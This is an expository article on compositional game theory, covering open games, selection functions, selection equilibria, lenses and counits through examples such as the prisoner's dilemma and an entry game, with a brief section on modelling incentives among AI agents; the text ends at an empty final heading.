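# Open games and compositional game theory as models of strategic agents

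## Games, equilibria and the problem of building large games from small ones

Compositional game theory is a branch of game theory and theoretical computer science that builds models of strategic situations by joining smaller models together. Its basic object is the open game, a piece of a game that other pieces can attach to. Jules Hedges, a mathematician and computer scientist, found the definition in 2015, and a small group of computer scientists and economists has since extended it and written software based on it. The theory changes how games are written down but keeps most of the older account of what counts as a solution, so this section starts with that account.

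### Players, strategies and equilibria

In economics, a game has players who choose moves under fixed rules. Their combined choices determine each player's payoff, a number measuring how much that player likes the result. A player's strategy assigns a move to every situation in which the player might have to act, including situations that never arise. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player.

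The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With the payoffs that Ghani, Hedges and colleagues chose in *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), it looks like this, the first player's payoff standing first in each cell:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
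| **First player: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A game's normal form is a table with one cell for every strategy profile. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given what the others are doing. Against a cooperator, defecting gives a payoff of 3 and cooperating gives 2. Against a defector, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. So D is the best response to either strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium here is (D,D), although both players would get a higher payoff at (C,C).

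The same fact can be stated using the best response relation, which open games use throughout. This relation links each profile to the profiles in which every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies in the first profile. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four profiles link only to (D,D). The equilibria are the relation's fixed points, the profiles that link to themselves.

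When players move in turn, a game tree is more informative than a table. It branches at each decision and has payoffs at its tips. In an entry game, for example, a firm decides whether to enter an incumbent's market. If it stays Out, the game ends with payoffs (0,2), with the entrant's payoff listed first. If it goes In, the incumbent either Accommodates, for (1,1), or Fights a price war, for (-1,-1). The incumbent's strategy is its plan for the case of entry, so there are four strategy profiles, two of which are Nash equilibria. In (In, Accommodate), the entrant gets 1 but would get 0 by staying out, and the incumbent gets 1 but would get -1 by fighting. In (Out, Fight), the entrant gets 0 but would get -1 by going in, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans, because it never has to act on the plan.

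Most people feel that something is wrong with (Out, Fight). The incumbent's threat is empty, because fighting would hurt the incumbent too if the entrant did go in. Game theorists exclude this equilibrium by using subgames. A subgame is the part of a tree that starts at one decision and runs to the end, provided the players know they have reached that decision. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After In, the only equilibrium is to accommodate, so (In, Accommodate) is the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Working from the last decision to the first in this way is called backward induction. The online textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* credits subgame perfection to Reinhard Selten in 1965. Open games in their original form do not exclude (Out, Fight), because both equilibria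 are fixed points of the best response relation that Ghani and colleagues define for sequential games.

### What it would mean for games to compose

Programmers call a system compositional when they can build it by joining smaller systems and its behaviour follows from the behaviour of the parts and the way they are joined. *Towards compositional game theory* (Hedges, 2016), the doctoral thesis that set out the theory, gives ordinary programming languages as an example. A programmer combines code blocks by sequencing, loops and function calls, and can then use the result while remembering only its interface. Likewise, an engineer can fit a pump into an oil refinery by knowing how it behaves, without knowing its blueprints. For Hedges, the important property is that an interface does not become much more complicated as the system behind it grows.

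Classical game theory offers nothing similar. Suppose a regulator joins the entry game, moving first and choosing one of three policies that both firms observe. No operation combines the old game with a regulator to produce the new game, so the modeller has to draw a new tree. Each firm now needs a plan for each policy, which gives it eight strategies instead of two, and the normal form grows from 4 cells to 192. The tree grows much less, to nine tips, which is one reason economists draw trees. But either format can become too large. A game in which twenty players move simultaneously, with two moves each, already requires more than a million cells or tips.

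Backward induction solves the subgames of a game tree separately, but each subgame includes everything that can follow until the end of play. The entrant's decision on its own, with what follows left unspecified, is therefore not a game in the classical sense.

Teams can maintain software with millions of lines of code, but nobody works with strategic models of comparable size, and Hedges attributes the difference to game theory's lack of composition. This is an argument by analogy, unsupported by measurement. In a later talk, *Compositional game theory*, Hedges goes further and calls normal-form and tree-form games unsuitable for anything beyond toy problems. That claim is too strong, because auction theorists handle any number of bidders by exploiting symmetry. The criticism applies better to systems with many unlike parts that the modeller keeps changing.

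One good reason game theory went without composition for so long is that joining players produces behaviour that none of them shows alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player maximises their own payoff, yet the pair does not maximise anything obvious, since a single agent controlling both moves would choose (C,C). If the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperation can become an equilibrium. So one cannot find the equilibria of a large game by combining the equilibria of its pieces. Hedges regards such emergent effects as the opposite of compositionality.

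The solution is to describe how each piece behaves in every possible environment. In the entry game, the entrant's best move depends on the incumbent. Out is worth 0 either way, while In is worth 1 if the incumbent would accommodate and -1 if it would fight. But given any assignment of values to the two moves, the entrant chooses whichever has the larger value. A rule of this kind, from valuations to good choices, is called a selection function. When every piece is described this way, the descriptions of the parts contain enough information to determine the behaviour of the whole in any environment, including its emergent behaviour. Programmers call this technique continuation-passing style.

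### Boxes and wires

This section needs only a little category theory, the mathematics of joining things. A category has objects, which can be pictured as kinds of wire, and morphisms, which can be pictured as boxes with one wire entering on the left and one leaving on the right. Genovese's *Compositionality*, a set of slides for programmers, starts with a box that takes in a number and outputs that number plus one. Two boxes can be joined end to end when the wire leaving one is the same kind as the wire entering the other. If G comes first and H second, mathematicians write the result as H∘G, with the second box on the left. Two laws require that three boxes in a row give the same result whichever pair is joined first, and that every kind of wire has a box that does nothing, equivalent to a longer piece of wire.

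In a monoidal category, boxes can also be placed side by side, with neither feeding into the other. This operation is the monoidal product, written G⊗H. It must be compatible with joining boxes end to end. For two rows of two boxes, joining each row and then stacking the rows must give the same result as stacking the boxes in pairs and then connecting the pairs. In a *symmetric* monoidal category, wires may also cross. Under these laws, a drawing of boxes and wires, called a string diagram, has exactly one meaning however one reads it.

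Games placed side by side are played simultaneously, and games placed end to end are played one after the other. Ghani and colleagues combine both in an example where a monopolist sets the price of tyres, then two rival carmakers see the price and choose how much to produce without seeing each other's decision. The diagram has one box followed by a stack of two. A finished game such as the prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs filled in, is a box with no loose wires. The new feature is a set of wires running from right to left, which carry payoffs back to the players reasoning about them while moves travel forward. An open game handles both directions with a pair of functions called a lens.

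### Where the theory came from

Two earlier lines of work, both from outside economics, supplied the ingredients. *A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality* (Pavlovic, 2009) treated a game as a process in the computer scientist's sense, something like a program that takes the players' moves and the current position and returns payoffs and a new position. Each player programs a response to the others' moves, and an equilibrium is a fixed point of the combined responses. If the players program best responses, the fixed points are the Nash equilibria. Other programs give other equilibria. Under what Pavlovic calls the constructive response, a player may decline a profitable switch if the opponent's self-interested reply would leave the player worse off than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, (C,C) can therefore be an equilibrium, because a player who moves from C to D gains 1 only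 until the other also defects, and then both get 1 instead of 2. Pavlovic concedes that nothing guarantees (C,C), since an opponent who plays ordinary best responses will exploit the cooperator. The paper proposed a research field called "abstract game theory", and Hedges places the thesis within it. This line of work did not yet have a way to compose games together with their equilibria. According to Ghani and colleagues, a 2013 follow-up by Achim Blumensath and Viktor Winschel composed the dynamics of games but left out the equilibria.

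The other line began in proof theory. In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion and Backward Induction* (2010), Escardó and Oliva explained bar recursion, a technique for extracting computations from proofs, as play in a sequential game. Their games do not mention players. Each round has a set of moves and a goal, and when every goal comes with a selection function, a certain product of those functions computes an optimal strategy for the whole game. Backward induction is one instance of this construction. Unlike Pavlovic's theory, this one included dependence on an environment, but it covered only moves made in turn. Oliva gave Hedges, then a doctoral student, the task of extending it to simultaneous moves, and *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals* (2013) extended Nash's theorem on the existence of mixed-strategy equilibria to finite games of the new kind.

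Hedges spent January to April 2015 in the economics department at Mannheim with Philipp Zahn and Winschel, who had been arguing that mathematical economics needed a new foundation. According to Hedges's memoir, *The pre-history of open games*, the first attempt was modelled on Pavlovic's paper. It already had sets of strategy profiles and a function from observations to moves, both of which survive unchanged, but nearly everything else was wrong. Hedges typed candidate definitions into an interpreter for the programming language Haskell, tested them by brute force and ruled them out until only one was left. That definition worked, although it had seemed the least likely to. In the thesis, Hedges admits to still struggling to understand the resulting definitions intuitively.

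A conference rejected the first paper as too preliminary. Neil Ghani, a computer scientist, joined and rewrote it, but a journal's special issue rejected that version too. Hedges, Ghani, Winschel and Zahn then rewrote the text from scratch for the 2018 Logic in Computer Science conference, which accepted it. The paper's main results check the framework against the older theory. When a simultaneous game, or a sequential game in which everyone sees all earlier moves, is built from single decisions, the composite has exactly the classical best response relation, and therefore the classical Nash equilibria. These first results cover only pure strategies, those without randomisation.

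Compositional game theory leaves some problems of game theory unsolved. Hedges says that it does not help to choose among several equilibria or to model players who can renegotiate the rules, and that it assumes everyone knows the structure of the game. In the slides for *Compositional game theory*, Hedges (2018) adds that experiments such as the ultimatum game have refuted equilibrium as a prediction of what people do.

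### Why models of AI incentives might need it

AI researchers have begun to ask questions from game theory. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for better descriptions of the incentives and equilibrium outcomes that arise among AI agents and the people overseeing them. *Institutional AI* (2026) treats safety as a problem of mechanism design, which means setting rules so that self-interested agents produce a good result, and aims to change the payoffs that a collective of AI agents faces. These systems contain many learning agents, the markets they trade in, and monitors that watch some of them. Each new channel of observation multiplies the number of strategies, as the regulator did in the entry game, and a single payoff table soon becomes too large to use. Engineers also keep replacing the components, so it is useful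 to build models from reusable parts.

The most direct case for open games comes from their makers. *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023), from the CyberCat Institute, a nonprofit that Hedges co-founded, recommends the institute's own software for simulating markets and supply chains in which AI systems make the decisions. It claims that the software makes building a model two orders of magnitude faster and cheaper, but gives no comparison that would let readers check this. Once built, a model still has to be solved. Strass (2026) reminds students in *Sequential Games with Perfect Information* that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a normal-form game is PPAD-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it. Ghani and colleagues hoped that algorithms could exploit the way a game was put together, but their paper leaves this to future work.

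UK AISI also asks which notion of equilibrium suits AI agents, and the entry game shows why this question is still open. If the incumbent can reveal its source code and so prove that it will fight, its threat is credible. Subgame perfection would then rule out (Out, Fight), even though that is the outcome to expect.

It can also be unclear how many players a game has. Competing firms may buy pricing algorithms from the same supplier, and thousands of businesses may consult a single language model, so that decisions which look independent are connected. According to CyberCat Institute, simple learning algorithms can settle on prices above the Nash equilibrium, but in its own research the effect disappeared when the algorithms trained independently. Nash equilibrium assumes that one player can change strategy while the others keep theirs, which is impossible for two identical copies of a deterministic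 program given the same input. If such copies play the prisoner's dilemma, changing the program changes both moves, so the only possible outcomes are (C,C), worth 2 to each, and (D,D), worth 1 to each. Anyone modelling such a market therefore has to decide whether it contains two players or one player who moves twice, since in this example the first model predicts (D,D) and the second predicts (C,C).

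## Selection functions as a description of what an agent wants

The entrant's selection function in the entry game picked whichever move was worth more, but a selection function can express many other goals. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, define it using a set X of options and a set R of rewards. A valuation is a function k: X → R that assigns a reward to each option. A multi-valued selection function has the form

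δ: (X → R) → P(X)

where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Given a valuation k, it returns the set δ(k) of options that the agent considers good. This set may contain several options, and for some goals it may be empty.

The input is a whole valuation because whether an option is good depends on the payoffs of the alternatives. A payoff of 1 from going In is the best available if Out is worth 0, but not if Out is worth 2. The valuation also contains everything the agent needs to know about the other players. Once the incumbent has a plan, the rules determine a payoff for each of the entrant's moves, and the entrant faces an ordinary decision. Hedges adopts a slogan for this in the thesis, "to know an agent is to know her preferred moves in every context".

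### Maximising and other goals

The usual goal in economics is argmax, which selects every option that does at least as well as all the others:

argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X}

*A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three options, where A is worth 1, B is worth 0.5 and C is worth 0. Argmax selects {A}. If B's value rises to 1, argmax selects {A,B}. If B's value rises to 2, argmax selects {B}, although A is still worth 1.

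Other agents would treat the original three values differently. The same paper gives the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the values are prices, this rule selects {B}. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) uses a rule called ε-argmax, which accepts any option whose value is within ε of the best. With ε = 0.5, it selects {A,B}.

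Selection functions do not require rewards to be numbers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but cannot compare either of them with C. One natural way to define this agent's selection function is to have it return every option except those that the agent likes less than another available option, which gives {A,C}. No utility function can reproduce these preferences. The agent would accept either A or C when choosing between them, so they would need equal utility, and so would B and C. A and B would then have equal utility too, but the agent prefers A to B.

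An agent may also care about how an outcome comes about. Hedges, Oliva and colleagues (2015), in *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, describe someone who takes the most lucrative legal action but will consider illegal ones if any pays more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, the only legal action pays 5 and the only illegal action pays 8. This person takes the 5. If the two actions swap payoffs, the person takes the 8, even though the same sums are on offer. Hedges and colleagues call such goals context-dependent because the good outcomes depend on which option leads to which outcome. Argmax is context-independent because the list of attainable payoffs is enough to determine the best one.

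### Matching and differing

When the options and outcomes come from the same set, an agent can aim for an option that leads to itself. The selection function for this goal is fix(k) = {x : x = k(x)}. Its opposite is anti-fix(k) = {x : x ≠ k(x)}. With two options, A and B, only four valuations are possible:

| Outcome of choosing A | Outcome of choosing B | fix selects | anti-fix selects |
|---|---|---|---|
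| A | A | {A} | {B} |
| B | B | {B} | {A} |
| A | B | {A,B} | nothing |
| B | A | nothing | {A,B} |

Ghani and colleagues build three familiar games from these two goals. Two players choose A or B simultaneously, and the outcome that each player evaluates is simply the other's move. If the second player chooses A, the first player's valuation is A whatever the first player does, which is the top row of the table. A first player with the goal fix then selects A, and one with the goal anti-fix selects B. Testing each player's move in this way for all four profiles gives the following results:

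| Profile | Both fix | Both anti-fix | First fix, second anti-fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | equilibrium | both would switch | second would switch |
| (A,B) | both would switch | equilibrium | first would switch |
| (B,A) | both would switch | equilibrium | first would switch |
| (B,B) | equilibrium | both would switch | second would switch |

The first game is a coordination game, as when two strangers try to pick the same meeting place in New York. The second is an anti-coordination game. The third is matching pennies, in which one player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ, and it has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Each game has the same best response relation as its textbook version, where a player gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, but the modeller does not have to choose any numbers.

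### Selection equilibrium

A higher-order simultaneous game has a set of options X_i for each player i, a set R of outcomes, an outcome function q that maps each strategy profile to an outcome, and a selection function δ_i for each player. The outcome function describes the rules and the selection functions describe the players' goals, so a modeller can change either without changing the other.

Given a profile σ, player i's valuation k_i maps each move x to the outcome under q when player i plays x and everyone else keeps to σ. The profile is a selection equilibrium if σ_i ∈ δ_i(k_i) for every player i, meaning that each player's actual move is among the moves that player considers good.

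In a classical game, the outcome is a list of payoffs and each player applies argmax to their own entry. The condition σ_i ∈ δ_i(k_i) then means that player i cannot get a higher payoff than at σ by changing only their own move. By definition, σ is a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when this holds for every player.

The best-known example with other goals comes from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest. In Hedges's simplified account, a company succeeds if enough people invest in it, so an investor has no favourite company and tries to go with the majority. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) turns this into a majority vote by three judges between contestants A and B. The first judge wants A to win. The other two only want to have voted for the winner, so their selection function is fix.

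In the profile AAB, only the third judge votes for B. The first two votes already elect A, so the third judge's valuation is A for both options. Here fix selects {A}, which excludes the judge's actual vote, so AAB is not an equilibrium. In ABB, the second judge's vote decides the winner, so both options are fixed points, including the judge's actual vote for B. The same is true of the third judge. The first judge cannot change the result and has no reason to switch, so ABB is an equilibrium. The full set of selection equilibria is AAA, ABB, BAA and BBB.

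In BAA and BBB, the first judge votes against their own favourite, which is hard to believe even though the vote makes no difference. Hedges handles such cases by narrowing the selection function so that a judge who is indifferent between the results votes for their favourite, which leaves only AAA and ABB.

The contest also shows why it is better to select moves than outcomes. Suppose a modeller described the third judge by a set of good outcomes. In AAB, the good outcome for this judge is a win for A, so the judge would count as satisfied despite voting for B. If all three judges want to vote for the winner, all eight profiles are equilibria under the outcome-based definition, but only AAA and BBB are selection equilibria. For maximisers the two definitions give the same equilibria, which may be why the difference was easy to miss. Hedges and colleagues noticed it only after a prototype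 program had enumerated the equilibria.

Modellers must also decide what a selection function returns when no option meets the goal. Ghani and colleagues let fix and anti-fix return the empty set. In the papers on voting, they return every option, on the grounds that an agent who is bound to fail is indifferent. Under majority voting, a vote for one contestant never causes the other to win, so this choice does not affect judges who use fix. It does matter if all three judges use anti-fix and want to be in the minority. In any split vote, the two judges on the winning side each have a deciding vote and cannot avoid siding with the winner. All six split votes are therefore equilibria if anti-fix returns every option, but the game has no equilibria if it returns the empty set.

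### The Nash product

The operation that combines separate players' selection functions is the Nash product, written ⊠. Suppose the first player has options X and selection function ε, and the second has options Y and selection function η. A joint valuation k assigns to each pair of moves a reward k₁(x,y) for the first player and k₂(x,y) for the second. Capucci and colleagues define the product as follows, with a dash for the move that varies:

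(ε⊠η)(k) = {(x,y) : x ∈ ε(k₁(−,y)) and y ∈ η(k₂(x,−))}

In the prisoner's dilemma, both selection functions are argmax. D is the best response to either move, so argmax returns {D} for both k₁(−,C) and k₁(−,D), and the same holds for the second player. (D,D) is therefore the only profile in which each player's move is selected given the other's, so (argmax⊠argmax)(k) = {(D,D)}.

The same calculation gives the pure Nash equilibria of any two-player game with payoffs, so Ghani regards Nash equilibrium as a concept derived from argmax and the product. Escardó and Oliva's product is a different operation. It applies to players who move in turn and computes backward induction.

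### Two maximisers are not one maximiser

The product of two selection functions is again a selection function, as if one agent were choosing both moves. The product of two maximisers need not be a maximiser, though, so a modeller cannot always replace a team with a single agent that has a suitable utility. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a single agent maximising the sum of the payoffs selects (C,C), for a total of 4, while the pair selects (D,D), for a total of 2.

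This comparison does not rule out that the pair is maximising something other than the sum, but adding a second game does. The second game exchanges the payoffs of (C,D) and (D,C), so when only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets 3 and the defector gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating now gives 2 and defecting gives 0. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1. The product therefore selects only (C,C). In both games, (C,C) gives each player 2 and (D,D) gives each player 1. To match the product, a single maximiser would have to rank (D,D) above (C,C) in the first game and below it in the second. No fixed ranking can do both, even one that depends on the moves as well as the payoffs.

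Hedges sees this as a reason to allow goals other than maximisation from the start. A theory that recognised only maximisers could describe each player in the prisoner's dilemma but could not describe the pair in the same terms. General selection functions can describe both, but some ways of joining games remain difficult. Capucci and colleagues call selection functions highly non-compositional, and modellers often choose them only after building the rest of the game.

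### What the generality buys and costs

The main gain is that a modeller can state a goal once and reuse it. To give payoffs to the two judges who want to back the winner, the modeller has to work out the result of each of the eight profiles, check each judge's vote against it and enter a 1 or a 0. If the rules change so that the contestant with fewer votes wins, the modeller has to do all of this again, but the selection function fix stays the same.

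*Higher-Order Game Theory* also makes the stronger claim that selection functions can describe goals for which no utility function exists. For the judges, this is true only if utility must depend on the winner alone. A wins in both AAA and AAB, but the third judge succeeds only in AAA. A utility that depends on the whole profile can assign these different values, and Hedges and colleagues proved in 2014 that such a utility always exists if the selection functions never return the empty set. One such utility gives each player 1 when their move is among those they consider good, and 0 otherwise. A player with 0 can always get 1 by switching to a good move, because the switch leaves that player's own valuation unchanged. The pure Nash equilibria of the new game are therefore exactly the selection equilibria of the old one. For any single game, selection functions add convenience but no new patterns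 of pure equilibria.

The argument for selection functions is that payoffs constructed to match an agent's choices explain little. Hedges and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a person who keeps to a moral rule may end up with an outcome they do not want in any sense. A modeller can invent a preference that leads to the same choice, but it misdescribes why the person acted and may fail to predict what they will do under different rules.

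The drawback is the loss of any result that assumes maximisation, which Hedges fears may be most of the literature on game theory. For example, there is no general definition of a dominant strategy, and the treatment of mixed strategies for arbitrary selection functions was still an open problem in the 2016 thesis. Converting the game to payoffs of 0 and 1 gets around the second difficulty, because Nash's existence theorem applies to the converted game if it is finite.

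The other drawback is that almost any behaviour fits some selection function. Even an agent who always picks the same option, whatever the consequences, has one. With two options and two outcomes there are four valuations, and each allows three non-empty selections, which makes 81 selection functions that never return the empty set. Only three of them maximise a ranking of the outcomes: one for preferring A, one for preferring B and one for indifference. Saying that an agent has a selection function therefore predicts nothing until one specifies which. A specific proposal is testable because it covers every valuation, but a single observation leaves many candidates. If a judge with the deciding vote is willing to choose A, 54 of the 81 remain, including those for a judge who prefers A, a judge who wants to side with the winner and a judge who wants to side with the loser.

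## Lenses and the definition of an open game

A selection function picks out the good options for a given valuation. It does not specify what the agent knows before choosing or where the valuation comes from. In a game built from parts, the neighbouring parts supply both, since information comes from earlier moves and payoffs depend on later ones. An open game therefore needs connections in both directions, which lenses provide.

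### Lenses

Let X, S, Y and R be sets. A lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) is a pair of functions:

get: X → Y

put: X × R → S

Programmers use lenses to read and change one part of a larger piece of data. *Coherence for Lenses and Open Games* (Hedges, 2017) gives the example of a lens that reads the first number in a pair and allows a truth value to replace it. Given (3,7), the lens's get function returns 3. Given the same pair and the new value "true", its put function returns (true,7). The put function needs the original pair as an input because the 7 appears nowhere else.

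Programmers usually require lenses to obey laws, such as the law that writing back a value just read leaves the data unchanged. Game theory needs lenses without these laws. In the example, this law cannot be stated, because get returns a number and put accepts only truth values. Hedges reinvented these lenses under another name, and the computer scientist Jeremy Gibbons later recognised them as lenses. Another colleague suggested calling them "outlaw lenses".

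A lens from (X,S) to (Y,R) can be followed by a lens from (Y,R) to (Z,Q). With subscripts 1 and 2 for the first and second lens, the composite is:

get(x) = get₂(get₁(x))

put(x,q) = put₁(x, put₂(get₁(x), q))

For the data ((3,7),5), suppose a first lens reads the inner pair and a second reads the first number in that pair, so the composite get returns 3. To replace the 3 with "true", the backward calculation, the composite put, begins with a forward step that uses get₁ to recover (3,7). It then uses put₂ to make (true,7) and put₁ to make ((true,7),5).

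Two special kinds of lens, states and costates, matter for games. A state is a lens from (1,1) to (X,S), where 1 is a set with a single element, ∗. Its get picks one element of X and its put can only return ∗, so a state amounts to an element x. A costate is a lens from (Y,R) to (1,1). Its get can only return ∗, and its put amounts to a function k: Y → R, the kind of valuation that selection functions take as input. Placing a costate k after a lens gives a new costate, which sends x to put(x, k(get(x))). The lens thus turns a valuation of later results into a valuation of what came before.

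### Observations, moves, payoffs and coutility

An open game from (X,S) to (Y,R) gives each of the four sets a role:

| Set | Elements | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| X | observations the players can make | in from earlier stages |
| Y | moves | out to later stages |
| R | payoffs, or other outcomes the players care about | back in from later stages |
| S | coutility | back out to earlier stages |

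Coutility is the value that an open game passes back to whatever came before it. Ghani and colleagues illustrate it with someone who gets a bonus and gives the money to a friend who knows about champagne. The friend sees the bonus and the sum, orders from a shop that the model leaves unspecified, and hands over a bottle. In the friend's part of the game, the bonus and the sum are the observation, the order is the move, and what the shop supplies acts as the payoff. The bottle the friend hands over is the coutility, and it determines the payoff of the person who gave the money. None of these values has to be a number. For example, S, the set of coutilities, could be a set of types of wine.

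This backward step may need the observation. Suppose the friend received 50 euros, paid 35 and must return the change. The coutility is then the bottle and 15 euros. Calculating the change requires both the 35, which the shop determines, and the 50, which was part of the observation.

The backward step may also need the strategy. Hedges's thesis describes a player who repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and multiplies future payoffs by β for each stage of delay. If the current move is worth q and the later stages are together worth r, this stage passes back the coutility q + βr, which depends on the strategy because the strategy determines the current move and therefore q. With β = 0.5, q = 3 and r = 4, the coutility is 5, which the previous stage uses as its own r.

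Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, found that learning algorithms need a similar backward function to be composed. Suppose one algorithm learns a function from A to B and another learns a function from B to C. Training examples for the combined system are pairs (a,c), so they don't include the target in B that the first algorithm needs. Every algorithm therefore has a request function, which computes an input that would have given an output closer to the target, and the second algorithm's request becomes the first one's target. With its parameters fixed, the first algorithm has the form of a lens from (A,A) to (B,B). The similarity to games is limited to this form, since a request is a corrected input, while coutility is a value that some agent may care about.

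### The definition

An open game G: (X,S) → (Y,R) has four components:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles
- a play function P: Σ × X → Y
- a coplay function C: Σ × X × R → S
- a best response function B, which assigns a relation on Σ to every context (x,k), where x is an element of X and k is a function from Y to R

As before, (σ,σ′) ∈ B(x,k) means that σ′ is a best response to σ, but now in the particular context (x,k). Here x describes what happened before the game, and k describes what each possible result would lead to.

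An open game can contain several players. Suppose a first player observes x and chooses a, and then a second player observes x and a and chooses b. A profile consists of two functions, σ₁ and σ₂, and the play function returns the pair (σ₁(x), σ₂(x, σ₁(x))).

Lenses shorten the definition of an open game. For each strategy profile σ, the play function is the get and the coplay function is the put of a lens G_σ from (X,S) to (Y,R). A context consists of a state x and a costate k. An open game is therefore a family of lenses, one for each strategy profile, with a best response relation on the profiles for every context. CyberCat Institute (2024) accordingly starts its tutorial on programming an open games engine with lenses.

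*Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* (Atkey, Kupke and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the last component from a relation to a record of which profiles are equilibria in each context. For the prisoner's dilemma, this records that (D,D) is the equilibrium but not that D is also the best response at the other three profiles. Hedges keeps the full relation because it helps prove that equilibria exist and distinguishes games with the same equilibria.

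Ghani and colleagues place no further conditions on the four components, so the definition also admits objects that nobody would call games, such as one whose best responses are unrelated to its payoffs. The choice of basic pieces and the rules for joining them make the theory a theory of games. The three kinds of basic piece are decisions, functions and counits.

### A decision, worked through

A decision is an open game with one player, who observes an element of X and chooses an element of Y. If the player maximises a numerical payoff, its type is (X,1) → (Y,ℝ), where ℝ is the set of real numbers, and its components are:

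- Σ = the set of all functions from X to Y
- P(σ,x) = σ(x)
- C(σ,x,r) = ∗
- (σ,σ′) ∈ B(x,k) exactly when σ′(x) ∈ argmax(k)

The coplay function returns only ∗ because a decision on its own passes nothing back. The old strategy σ stands for what the other players do, and there are none here, so it does not affect the last condition. For a player with a different goal, the modeller replaces argmax with another selection function and, if necessary, ℝ with another set of outcomes.

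Suppose the entrant from the entry game now faces no incumbent but sees a report on demand, which is High or Low, before choosing In or Out. Entering is worth 2 if demand is high and -1 if it is low, and staying out is always worth 0. This gives two contexts to consider. The first is (High, k_H), with k_H(In) = 2 and k_H(Out) = 0. The second is (Low, k_L), with k_L(In) = -1 and k_L(Out) = 0. There are four strategies:

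| Strategy | After High | After Low | In context (High, k_H) | In context (Low, k_L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enter | In | In | gets 2, best response | gets -1 |
| Follow the report | In | Out | gets 2, best response | gets 0, best response |
| Defy the report | Out | In | gets 0 | gets -1 |
| Never enter | Out | Out | gets 0 | gets 0, best response |

In the first context, argmax(k_H) = {In}, so a strategy is a best response if it plays In after High. The relation B(High, k_H) links each of the four strategies to "always enter" and "follow the report", which makes eight pairs. Those two strategies are its fixed points and therefore the equilibria in this context. In the second context, the equilibria are "follow the report" and "never enter".

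"Always enter" counts as a best response in the first context even though it would lose money after a Low report. The condition tests σ′ only at the observation in the context, so the plan for the other observation can be anything. For the same reason, the condition does not rule out the empty threat in (Out, Fight).

The function k assigns payoffs to moves alone, so the example needed a separate k for each report. A complete model would use one payoff rule for both cases. The report would then have to go to both the entrant and the payoff rule, which requires a component that copies information.

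### Functions and counits

Any two functions f: X → Y and g: R → S give an open game without players, (f,g): (X,S) → (Y,R):

- Σ = {∗}
- P(∗,x) = f(x)
- C(∗,x,r) = g(r)
- (∗,∗) ∈ B(x,k) in every context

The function that sends x to (x,x) copies the demand report so the entrant and the payoff rule can both use it. The function that sends every x to ∗ deletes x, and a modeller uses it to keep a later player from seeing a move. A backward function can change payoffs before they reach an earlier stage. For example, g(r) = 0.8r describes a 20 per cent tax. More generally, every lens gives an open game with no players and a single strategy.

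A function is always in equilibrium because it has no players. In Hedges's account, a profile should fail to be an equilibrium only because some player would gain by changing strategy. The convention is also practical, since a composite game is in equilibrium only if all its components are. If a function were never in equilibrium, no game containing it would have an equilibrium.

The counit connects the two directions. For any set X, it is an open game ε: (X,X) → (1,1), also without players and always in equilibrium, with

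P(∗,x) = ∗

C(∗,x,∗) = x

A counit takes a value moving forward and sends it back, so an earlier agent can treat it as a payoff. Suppose demand is high and the payoff rule is q, with q(In) = 2 and q(Out) = 0. The modeller places q after the entrant's decision as a forward function, followed by a counit for real numbers. If the entrant chooses In, q produces 2 and the counit returns it to the entrant.

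By the formula for composing lenses, composing q with the counit gives a costate that is q itself. The payoff rule can therefore be part of the context or a component of the game without changing the entrant's best responses. The modeller can also get the same costate by using a counit for moves, which sends back the move itself, and then applying q in the backward direction. Hedges calls the equality of these two constructions the counit law.

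### Why there is no reverse counit

A reverse counit would take a value moving backwards and send it forwards, turning a future payoff into something an agent could observe. It would have to be a lens from (1,1) to (X,X), with get: 1 → X and put: 1 × X → 1. The backward value is an input to put, which can only return ∗. The forward value comes from get, whose only input is ∗, so it is always the same element of X. If X has at least two elements, no lens of this type can pass the value on. In a string diagram, wires can therefore bend only from forwards to backwards.

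The backward wires therefore do not represent signals from the future. The entrant can work out that entering would bring 2, because k gives a payoff for every move it might make, but it cannot observe its actual payoff before choosing its move. At Winschel's suggestion, Hedges calls categories with this one-sided structure teleological, after *telos*, Aristotle's word for the purpose of an action.

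A modeller can drop this restriction, which is a choice about causality. *The game semantics of game theory* (Hedges, 2019) changes the definition so that the forward function may also depend on values from the future, and adds an "undefined" result for calculations that never finish. Reverse counits then exist. In matching pennies, each player can now make their move depend on the other's, which Hedges describes as causally absurd. The ordinary game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but Hedges finds four in this version. In each, one player commits to a side of the coin, and the other sees the choice and wins. If both wait to see the other's move, neither ever moves, but this is not an equilibrium because Hedges assumes that any player would rather move first and lose than wait for ever.

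### A contest between a system and its environment

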